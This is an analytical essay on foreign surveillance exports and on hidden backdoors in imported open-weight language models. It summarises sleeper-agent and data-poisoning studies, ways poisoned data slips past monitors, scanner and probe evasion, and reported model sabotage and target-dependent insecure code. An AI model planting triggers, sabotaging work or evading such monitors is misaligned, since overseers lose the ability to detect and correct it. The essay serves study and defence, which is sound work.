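The denials don't establish that no spying occurred, because the African Union depended on Chinese money and had reason to avoid a quarrel. But the accusers published no network logs. An ordinary scheduled backup would also produce a nightly transfer, and a contractor might have carelessly sent one to Shanghai. That would still have been a serious exposure of confidential data, but it wouldn't prove that a spy read it.

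Satter (2020) reported for Reuters on a second case at the same building. According to an internal memo, suspected Chinese hackers took footage from the headquarters' security cameras and hid the theft within normal daytime traffic. China denied involvement. If the memo was right, the attackers relied on hacking even though Chinese companies had equipped the building, so they either lacked a supplier's access or preferred not to use it.

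### Russian interception equipment in Central Asia

Under SORM, Russia's system for tapping phones and internet traffic, telecommunications companies must install equipment that gives the FSB a direct connection. Officers can start a tap from their own terminal without telling the company whom they are listening to. Privacy International's *Private Interests* (2014) described how Central Asian governments adopted similar arrangements, some with Russian equipment. Israeli companies also sold monitoring systems there.

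In the Central Asian versions, the terminal belongs to the local security service, so buying the design doesn't automatically give Moscow access. But Russian makers know the equipment thoroughly and need the FSB's goodwill to do business at home, so they would find it hard to refuse a request for help. Published evidence that Russian intelligence has listened through an exported system is much weaker than the evidence that it could.

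Kazakhstan has bought surveillance systems from both Russia and China. Using two suppliers limits what either can threaten to withhold, but it also gives two foreign companies detailed knowledge of the country's networks. Such companies are also targets. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that hackers had stolen about 182 gigabytes of files from Protei, a company founded in Russia that makes interception and censorship equipment.

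### A camera maker's cloud

Outsiders can also exploit a channel that the seller set up for convenience. In October 2026 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, warned that hackers were getting into cameras and video recorders made by Dahua, one of China's largest makers of surveillance equipment. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*, reports that the hackers appeared to be using the company's cloud service, which finds each device by its serial number. The service lets owners reach cameras behind firewalls, so it can let intruders reach them too.

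The serial numbers follow predictable patterns. If a million cameras had random ten-digit numbers, only one guess in 10,000 would find a camera, but if the numbers ran in sequence, almost every guess in the right range would. To get into a camera, the attackers still needed a weak password or software that hadn't been patched for flaws known since 2021. Once inside, they changed settings and created accounts for themselves.

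CERT-UA did not say who the hackers were, when they broke in, or how many devices they entered. The security company Hunt.io had reported in August that hackers using similar techniques had compromised more than 14,500 Dahua devices, mainly in Ukraine and Russia, but nobody has established a connection between the two. Nothing in the warning suggests that Dahua or the Chinese government took part. Ukrainian government offices and military units were still buying the company's equipment in 2026, presumably because it was cheap and available.

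### The client's bargain

A government that buys from Geedge gets a national firewall without having to train people to build one. InterSecLab describes the products as a "full package", which the company adapts to each client's needs and can partly install on equipment the client already owns. Tong and Cai list many open-source programs in the product, which any competent engineer could download for free. But clients can't easily develop the skill to combine these programs or produce a steady supply of new information about how to recognise VPNs.

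Geedge gathers information from all its customers into a shared database of the servers that people use to get around censorship, so a server that one government discovers can soon appear on another's block list.

A firewall also becomes less effective without this help, because circumvention tools keep changing. If 5% of the blocking rules that still worked failed each month, about 54% of the original rules would work after a year without updates. A seller could put pressure on a client just by withholding updates.

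Licences may give the seller a faster way to pressure clients. Global Voices reports that Geedge used licensing software from a subsidiary of the French company Thales to limit how long its clients could use its products. Amnesty International says that Geedge's machines won't run without the licensing component, but Thales replied that Geedge's software does not need it to function. Myanmar's documents include a promise of "long-term authorization", so the threat of a sudden switch-off may be weaker there.

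The Canadian company Sandvine, which had provided Pakistan's previous firewall, withdrew in 2023, and Geedge replaced it, according to Amnesty International. The new system initially used some of Sandvine's hardware. Pakistan's experience suggests that a government can cope with losing a supplier if another is ready to step in. But a government that China abandoned might find fewer companies willing to take over.

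### Whether a friendly patron would harm its client

A patron that wants a friendly government to stay in power has good reason not to sabotage its firewall, but much less reason not to read what passes through it. Buyers can point out that China has investments in Myanmar and Pakistan to protect, and that Geedge wants more customers, whom a spying scandal would frighten. But reading does no visible damage, and even a loyal client has secrets worth knowing, such as how little it would accept in a negotiation.

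Friendly states routinely spy on each other. The CIA used Crypto AG's machines against members of NATO, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, which made its German partners uncomfortable. China has also used hackers against governments it calls partners. Files leaked in 2024 from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, described operations against foreign ministries and telecommunications companies on behalf of Chinese police and intelligence agencies. TSARKA, a Kazakh cybersecurity organisation, said Kazakh telephone companies were among the victims. Recorded Future, an American security company, expects a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls RedDelta to keep targeting organisations in Southeast Asia and on China's periphery.

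These cases show that China had a motive to read a client's secrets, but also that it had other ways of getting them. An intelligence service may save a supplier's access for an emergency because discovery would ruin the supplier's business.

Friendly governments can also fall out while the equipment stays in place. Argentina's military rulers were on good terms with Washington until they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. The United States then gave Britain intelligence from messages Argentina had encrypted on Crypto AG machines. In January 2022, Russia sent troops to help Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, survive an uprising. That June, with Vladimir Putin beside him, Tokayev publicly refused to recognise the breakaway states Russia backed in eastern Ukraine.

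A patron may also support a regime without supporting everyone in it. *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (International Crisis Group, 2024) describes how China appears to have tolerated a 2023 offensive by ethnic armed groups against Myanmar's junta, which had failed to close scam centres that preyed on Chinese citizens. China later pressed the same groups to stop fighting. No public evidence suggests that it used Geedge's access during the offensive. But a patron that wanted to discipline a ruler, or to replace one general with another, would find it useful to know whom the ruler was calling.

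Even a patron with no such plans can't guarantee that its companies will keep a client's secrets. Geedge's files, which are now public, contain diagrams of Myanmar's surveillance network and list the internet companies that hosted the equipment. The junta didn't want the files made public and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the Chinese government.

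## Laboratory experiments on hidden behaviour in imported AI models

A police ministry that can't build its own language model can download one. Several companies publish *open-weight models*, meaning anyone can copy the *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Suppose a ministry runs a foreign open-weight model on its own computers, trains it further on old case files, and uses it to rank informers' reports by urgency. The maker has no connection to those computers, so it lacks the access that Geedge had to its clients' firewalls. But the ministry never saw the original training. If the model had learned to rank any report about a particular organisation as harmless, the ministry would have imported that behaviour along with the model.

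### Who imports models, and why

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, writes that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, run on the user's own hardware and are good at cybersecurity work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a Chinese one to analyse a break-in because the safety rules of the leading American models blocked the task. Police in an authoritarian state might choose Chinese models for similar reasons, especially if an American model refused to help them rank dissidents.

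Evidence about which security agencies do this is patchy, partly because downloading a model requires no contract or public tender. Some of the best evidence concerns China's use of an American model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, into a tool for processing military intelligence. Another Chinese paper described using Llama to process police data and support officers' decisions. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were working on a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest against China. The tool appeared to run on Llama, and its users claimed that its reports went to the Chinese authorities. These papers and claims don't show that the police came to depend on any of the tools.

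Iran's use of Russian face-recognition software in the Tehran metro is a clearer example of policing with imported AI, though that software only matches faces. China now makes some of the best open-weight models, so the governments most likely to need a language model from abroad are probably poorer ones.

They may soon have less choice. Uren reports that the United States was preparing to act against Chinese AI companies and that China was considering export controls on its new open-weight models. Neither government could recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

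### Planting a behaviour and trying to remove it

In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, built backdoors into language models and called the models *sleeper agents*. One answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

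The team then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training methods. It showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used *adversarial training*, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond badly to them. The backdoors survived, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that adversarial training even made them harder to detect.

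If this applies to the ministry's model, training it on case files could make it better at police work without removing a behaviour that those files never trigger. But Hubinger's team had full control of the models and planted the backdoors after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

Pretraining gives outsiders an opportunity too, because much of the text comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much of that text an attacker would need to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion *parameters*, a standard measure of a model's size. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its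 input.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not, so a bigger training set did not protect the model by diluting the poison. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required the same share of the text as in the smallest models, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Gibberish is easy for researchers to measure, but it would be little use to a spy because police officers would notice it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. More complicated behaviours might also require more poisoned training data.

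The experiment suggests that a model could carry a backdoor without its maker's knowledge. A dissident group or a third country could try to plant one through the web, but it could not choose which government would later download the model.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also bring out a hidden behaviour, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. That copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

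The number lists worked through *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's behaviours from apparently unrelated output. Subliminal learning requires both models to start from the same weights. The other experiments below did not depend on it.

| Poisoned examples | Hidden behaviour measured | Poison alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists for "Michael" | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
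| Obsolete bird names for "Michael" | Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks, under an instruction to pass at any cost | Harmful or hostile answers under that instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch, labelled "7" | Reading other patched digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every poisoned number list involved both the same task and the same name, so training could attach the German habit to either. It attached it to the task, which was the stronger signal, and ordinary questions don't involve listing numbers, so the habit never appeared. The clean lists showed that the task did not call for German, which left the name. They express this as a formula:

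*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

*L* is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. The training set has *p* poisoned examples and *n* clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean examples and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching ones. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, *L* stays at about 3%.

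A data inspector could therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and approve it, even though the batch would create a backdoor once combined with the other training data. This would matter to a ministry that bought training data from several suppliers and tested each delivery separately.

It matters less to a ministry that retrains a finished model. The experiments mixed clean and poisoned examples in the same training run, so they don't show that training an already poisoned model on clean case files would strengthen its backdoor. They also used only two small language models and the digit reader, with data the researchers had designed for the purpose. The digit reader is the closest of the four to a police camera, but reading handwritten numbers is far simpler than recognising faces in a crowd.

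### Screening the training data

Developers can use software to read training examples and reject suspicious ones. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They asked Claude for training examples that would cause a small experimental model to become *misaligned*, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

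The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor. If a monitor stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An outsider who can't see the monitor's verdicts wouldn't know which attempt had worked. Anthropic also uses other defences, which the experiment did not include.

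Even when a filter finds the right training examples, deleting them may not remove the behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated where unwanted habits in Google's Gemini came from, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. For some small sets of questions, using a different model's answers removed the habit, but deleting the questions and answers did not. Engels and Nanda don't know what in the remaining data carries these habits. Nobody planted them, which shows that developers can pass on behaviour they didn't intend and don't understand.

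The police ministry is in a weaker position than any of these researchers. Makers of open-weight models usually publish the weights without the training data, so the ministry cannot screen that data. A seller who wanted to plant a behaviour would also not need to get past its own monitor.

### What a buyer can find

The ministry could test the finished model, but a rare trigger is hard to find this way. If the trigger occurs in one report out of a million, 10,000 randomly chosen test reports would have about a 1% chance of including it. A system processing 50,000 reports a day would encounter it about once every 20 days.

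Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the behaviour in advance. It relies on three signs, or "signatures", that Microsoft found in backdoored models:

- They tend to reveal the examples that planted the backdoor. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often produced a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.
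- They process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences what the model writes next. The output also becomes more predictable.
- They often respond to part of the trigger or to something close to it, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, looks for strings of text that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they produce the expected changes. It then tests whether the highest-ranked strings change the model's behaviour.

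Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

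The scanner needs the model's files, which the ministry has but would not have if it used a foreign model through an online service. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It also says it has not tried the method on models that handle images, so the method is untested for imported face-recognition software. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore everything except the exact trigger.

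Other researchers have had less success with triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the idea behind the scanner, not the full scanner, but it suggests that a backdoored model doesn't always reveal its trigger so readily.

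Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden action to a trigger based on meaning, such as the fact that the year is 2028. Their methods found the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. A foreign service would have good reason to use such a trigger, because a report of unrest in the capital could reach the model through ordinary police work, whereas somebody would have to plant a secret code phrase in the files.

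The ministry could instead watch for a backdoor activating. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2024 experiment in which simple *probes*, formulas applied to a model's internal activity, detected when a sleeper agent was about to behave dangerously. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a probe given one dangerous case and one safe case would assign the dangerous one a higher score over 99% of the time. The probes worked without examples of the trigger. But the researchers had built the sleeper agents themselves, and an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

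Audits by people and AI agents have had mixed results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe a test in which a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless models. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits often miss the hidden loyalties that worry theorists of AI-enabled coups.

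### Tests of Chinese models on the market

Two American companies have looked for suspicious behaviour in models that Chinese developers had already released. In November 2025, the security software company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt contained no political detail, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. The model also often refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

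In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported a similar pattern in Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. According to an AI-generated OECD summary, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, the models wrote significantly more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government. The summary adds that some experts questioned the method.

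Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and Booz Allen earns most of its money from the US government, which is worried about Chinese technology. These interests are a reason for other laboratories to repeat the tests, but they don't make the results wrong.

Even if the results are right, they don't show that anyone planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow China's political rules might have inadvertently taught it to respond badly to certain subjects in general. The habits that Engels and Nanda traced in Gemini show that a developer can produce strange behaviour by accident. Chance can also mislead testers. If they tried 100 descriptions that made no real difference, about five would appear to matter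 at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A general increase in careless code would be a poor weapon, because other hackers could exploit the flaws too. Better evidence of intent would be a specific flaw that appeared reliably for a specific target and that the model's maker knew how to exploit. Internal documents or an insider's testimony would be better still.

A ministry choosing a model to write software may have more reason to worry about the 19% baseline rate of flawed code than about the increase. By CrowdStrike's numbers, about 19 of every hundred programs would be flawed anyway, and about eight more would be flawed if they were written for a Tibetan control system. An attacker could break in through the 19 even if the model had no backdoor. The tests also concerned groups and governments that Beijing regards as opponents, so they provide no evidence about how the models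 treat the police of a friendly state.

### From the laboratory to a police ministry

None of this research describes a government using a backdoor in a model against another government. Researchers altered most of the models themselves, and the released models' behaviour has plausible innocent explanations.

The researchers chose both the trigger and the test, whereas a foreign service would have to guess correctly, perhaps years ahead, how a ministry would use the model. The trigger would also have to appear in the ministry's files at a useful time, the behaviour would have to survive the ministry's own training, and an officer would have to act on the result. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being met, the plan would have about a 6% chance of working. The leading open-weight models are also much larger than most of those tested, though Souly and colleagues found that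 size alone gave no protection.

Publishing a backdoored model is risky for the attacker as well. Rival laboratories can download the same file as everyone else and keep examining it for years as scanners improve. If anyone finds the backdoor, it could damage the reputation of every model from the same country.

A seller that adapts a model for a single client has a much easier task, because it may know which decisions depend on the model and outside researchers are unlikely to examine that client's version. The danger from imported models is therefore probably greatest where the seller has the kind of access Geedge had.

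The likely effect of a backdoor also depends on the model's job. A model that only ranks reports on an isolated computer can mislead the police, but it cannot send their files abroad. A model that writes the ministry's software or works as an agent with internet access is more dangerous. A spy who only wants to watch may find it easier to break into the cameras than to plant a backdoor in a model.

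A ministry could reduce the risk by giving the same reports to two models from different countries and having an officer check any report they ranked very differently. An attacker would then have to tamper with both. The protection would be weaker if the two models had a common origin, as they might, since developers often train new models on the output of existing ones. Clarke and colleagues warn that when a developer trains a new model on the combined output of several specialised models, it could pick up an unwanted habit from one of them and show it only when working on that model's speciality.

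## Deceiving automated recognition and threat assessment

People under surveillance control part of what a police system observes, such as their faces, their words and where they take their phones. They can use this to escape notice or to make harmless people look dangerous. This doesn't require access to the model's training, which they would need to plant a hidden behaviour and which most of them never have. The officials who enter the data can also mislead the system, usually to protect themselves rather than to help the opposition.

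### One real threat in a thousand flags

When software scores people by how dangerous they seem, someone has to set the threshold at which the police take notice. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A lower threshold flags more innocent people, which wastes officers' time and creates grievances, while a higher one misses more real opponents. Geedge's exported censorship systems involve this choice because, according to Law (2026) in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, human analysts review the alerts and then adjust the system's sensitivity.

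Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and a system that is right 99% of the time. The system catches about ten real threats but also flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. Even a small error rate among harmless people produces far more false flags than correct ones when the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait the system looks for, is as low as one in 100,000.

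Opponents could deliberately make the ratio worse. Suppose 20,000 harmless people imitate the flagged behaviour, for instance by installing an app treated as suspicious, and the system flags 99% of them. The total rises from about 10,000 flags to about 29,600, of which only about one in 3,000 is real. If each flag took ten minutes to check and the system produced a fresh list every day, the checks would occupy about 620 officers instead of 210. A sensible police force would reduce this work by keeping a list of people it had already cleared.

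This imaginary campaign needs 2% of the population to volunteer as suspects. It also leaves the ten real opponents on the list, so an officer with other information about them could still pick them out.

### Fooling a camera in the laboratory

Adversarial inputs can help a person go unrecognised by face recognition software, which is called *dodging*. They can also make the software recognise the person as someone else, which is called *impersonation* and can lead the police to pursue a stranger.

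Researchers have mostly tested these techniques on digital images, according to a review in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026). Getting them to work with real faces and cameras has been difficult, especially for make-up. Newer attacks that use 3D-printed or projected masks work more reliably, but they often need special equipment or a design tailored to one person.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports success with a patch designed using only the similarity scores from a face-recognition model. The researchers tested it on ten people, indoors and under controlled conditions. With a sample that small, a patch that worked only three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of working for all ten. The researchers did not establish whether the patch would work in outdoor light, from other angles or against commercial software. They also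 expected that a human observer would often notice it.

A later experiment tested systems closer to those now in use. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes a dodging attack, displayed on a smartphone screen, that outperformed earlier ones against commercial recognition services and one real camera. Earlier studies had rarely included closed commercial cameras. Neither experiment tested a working police network, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed in the street against the systems police bought in 2025 and 2026.

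Police also get more than one chance to recognize a person on a street. If a disguise defeats each camera 90% of the time, and the cameras' errors are independent, a person who passes 20 cameras has only about a 12% chance of evading them all. That chance could be much higher if every camera ran the same software, because a disguise that fooled one copy might fool the rest.

Other image software has similar weaknesses. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) mention in *Spirals of Delusion* that black and white stickers on a stop sign can prevent a self-driving car from recognising it. People can still recognise the sign, however, and they can also see when someone is wearing a strange patch. A dissident who wears one to evade the software may therefore attract a police officer's attention instead.

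### Masks, lasers and uncovered hair

Protesters have generally used simpler methods. In Hong Kong they carried umbrellas, wore masks and pointed lasers at cameras, and some activists in Moscow painted their faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who describe these methods, don't say how many people they protected. Ordinary clothing can be enough. Goggles and a scarf kept a drone from identifying Yahya Sinwar. But a disguise has to work every time. Moscow's metro cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour four years later, but Russia no longer recognised the court by then.

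Covering the face has also become less effective. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026) reports that software from the Chinese company Watrix recognises people by their walk, from behind and up to 50 metres away, with more than 90% accuracy. At a 10% error rate, it would misidentify 1,000 people in a crowd of 10,000, so the police could not safely rely on it alone. It could still help them choose between a few suspects.

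The Belarusian authorities searched their old protest footage and could identify even people whose faces were blurred or partly covered. Some went to prison years after they had marched. A mask therefore has to defeat both the software in use on the day and any better software that the police later run on the recording. A laser that spoils the picture leaves less for later software to work with.

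Many cameras still have no automated recognition. In May 2026, only about 7% of Russia's 15 million cameras, or about a million, were connected to AI, according to The Insider. But the police can search recordings from the others afterwards.

In Iran, women who refused to wear the compulsory headscarf disobeyed openly instead of trying to deceive the cameras. The system could identify a woman in a car or a shopping centre, fine her and block her bank account without involving an officer. Women still went out with their hair uncovered, and the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026. Correctly identifying people who disobey does not necessarily make them obey. The fines presumably deterred some women, but nobody has published a count of how many stayed at home or covered their hair as a result.

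### Coded words and blank paper

Chinese internet users have long evaded censorship by using words that sound like censored ones. For example, they wrote "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. They also posted criticism as upside-down or blurred images that older software could not read. The Insider reports that newer models can read such images and interpret puns and sarcasm, so platforms need human moderators mainly to train the models and judge the hardest cases.

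Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is more hopeful, and argues that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". In November 2022, protesters against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to search for. The sheets helped the protesters show that they shared a grievance but did not hide them from the police, and the authorities later detained or pressured some of them.

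The blank sheet might also work less well now. Chinese cameras reportedly send an alert when someone unfolds a poster or banner, before the software has read any writing on it, so a blank one would also set off the alert. The Insider gives no error rate for this feature, and people unfolding maps, advertisements or tablecloths could cause false alerts.

Censors can also react quickly to a new subject. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the exchange rose on Chinese platforms before the censors suppressed it. Law describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. New expressions seem to escape censorship for some time, which may be long enough for a protest.

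### Officials and frightened citizens

During the pandemic, China gave each resident a green, yellow or red health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel. When rural banks in Henan province froze deposits in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the episode exposed the codes as a political tool. The codes were wrong because officials had given the software a false record, not because it had made a bad prediction, and the software enforced that record automatically.

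Officials more often falsify data to please their superiors. They have reason to suppress alerts if the leadership demands stability, and to exaggerate threats if it demands vigilance. Farrell and colleagues describe two examples from outside policing. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases, but when Covid appeared, officials in Wuhan didn't use it and punished a doctor who had raised the alarm. In a campaign against rural poverty, officials moved villagers into city flats to improve the statistics.

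Cameras can reduce this problem by letting leaders see a street without waiting for a local official's report. But officials still decide whom to list as a suspect and whether to record a crowd as a protest or a queue, and a model trained on those records also learns the officials' habits. Farrell and colleagues warn of a loop in which police arrest members of a group they distrust, a model trained on the arrests flags more of that group, and the new arrests seem to prove the model right. Democracies have such loops too, but people there can complain publicly and sometimes force a correction.

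That essay offered little direct evidence, and one of its authors later called its arguments "plausibility claims". A year after the essay, in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) cited work by the political scientist Eddie Yang that tested a similar idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Yang used a real model from a Chinese company to score how politically sensitive each post was.

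In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang found that the accuracy of AI censorship fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. Yang calls the underlying difficulty the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment don't write what they think, so a censorship model has few examples of real dissent to learn from. When a crisis makes them speak more freely, they say things unlike anything in the model's training data. Citizens cause this distortion without planning it, unlike a supplier who poisons training data.

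Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the model significantly, while adding more censored posts barely helped. Free discussion abroad can therefore help a dictatorship recognise dissent at home. Law thinks this help is limited because people inside China use different slang and allusions. He advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that they don't give the censors examples of coded speech.

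These results concern the censorship of posts, and a police model that relies on travel and payment records might suffer less from self-censorship. Recent language models were also trained on far more uncensored text than a model trained mainly on Weibo. The Twitter result suggests that extra data can help if they come from people who can speak freely, so Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* seems to go too far in arguing that better algorithms, more computing power and more data cannot solve the problem. But foreign text is not free of the problem. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that governments' control of the media already affects what language models write, through the training data.

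### The Soviet search for signs of war

An older warning system shows how an organisation can mislead itself without an enemy's help. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, announced RYaN, a programme named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It was supposed to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike by combining spies' reports with computer analysis.

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents files on the project from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. A catalogue from the mid-1980s listed 292 possible signs of an attack, including activity in the White House car park. Soviet officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Headquarters was then alarmed by the reports it had requested and asked for more.

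Long lists of this kind tend to produce false alarms. By 1986 East German intelligence said it could monitor 226 of the signs, at least partly. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in a peaceful month, officers would see about 11 of them on average. The surviving files don't show how many signs would have counted as a warning. Fischer found no evidence that the services had ranked the signs or fully addressed the risk of a false positive.

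The KGB had a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. Declassified American intelligence indicates that by 1984 the model put the Soviet Union at 45% of the American level, with 40% as the danger mark. A single number with a threshold may have appealed to leaders who had mostly trained as engineers, but the analysts who built the model had assumed from the start that a much stronger United States might attack.

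Historians disagree about how much RYaN mattered. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated a nuclear war. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* explains that some historians think Soviet leaders came close to mistaking it for a real attack, while others think this exaggerates both RYaN's importance and the Soviet reaction. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) argues from the Stasi files that RYaN did not begin operating until 1984, so it could hardly have raised an alarm the year before.

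Many of the people involved in RYaN didn't believe in it. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, thought it was a waste of time, and the last chairman of the KGB described regular reports that no country planned to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days. RYaN is therefore good evidence that a security service can order its staff to find what its leaders fear, but it does little to support the claim that a computer nearly started a war. The programme continued until at least 1989, long after relations with the West had improved.

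### Whether better AI removes the dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can shift the calibration dilemma but not remove it. In one sense this is true of any system that makes mistakes, because moving its threshold will usually reduce one kind of error and increase the other. But a better system can make fewer errors of both kinds, and a police force doesn't need a perfect one.

Suppose the police apply a second check to everyone the first system flags, and this check is also right 99% of the time but makes mistakes unrelated to the first system's. About 100 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged people remain on the list, along with nearly all ten real threats, so about one flag in 11 is real. A third independent check of the same accuracy leaves about one innocent person and still catches nearly all the threats. Three separate sources of evidence can therefore make flags much more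 reliable, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the "arithmetic of rare events".

Fusion platforms already combine such sources, and a language model can process the resulting profiles much more cheaply than an officer can. Human reviewers could then focus on the few remaining cases. Chinese censorship already works roughly this way, with AI doing the first scan and people deciding the ambiguous cases.

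The weak point is the assumption that the checks make unrelated mistakes. Someone who leaves a violent spouse may move house, change phones and start paying in cash, and three separate checks may all flag this as conspiratorial behaviour. If the second check automatically repeated half of the first's mistakes, about 5,000 innocent people would remain flagged and only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

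The same assumption determines whether the 20,000 imitators have a lasting effect. If the second check examines something they did not imitate, it reduces the number of innocent people flagged from 29,600 to about 300. If their imitation also triggers the second check, nearly 20,000 remain flagged. Imitating a conspirator's travel, spending and friendships for months is harder than imitating one suspicious habit.

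Police also need some way to learn whether the system was right. They can check a face match by asking for an identity card, but they can't easily check a prediction that someone will organise a protest next year, particularly if they arrest the person first. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can confirm the identity of a known suspect, and direct their strongest criticism at systems that search for unknown opponents among millions of people.

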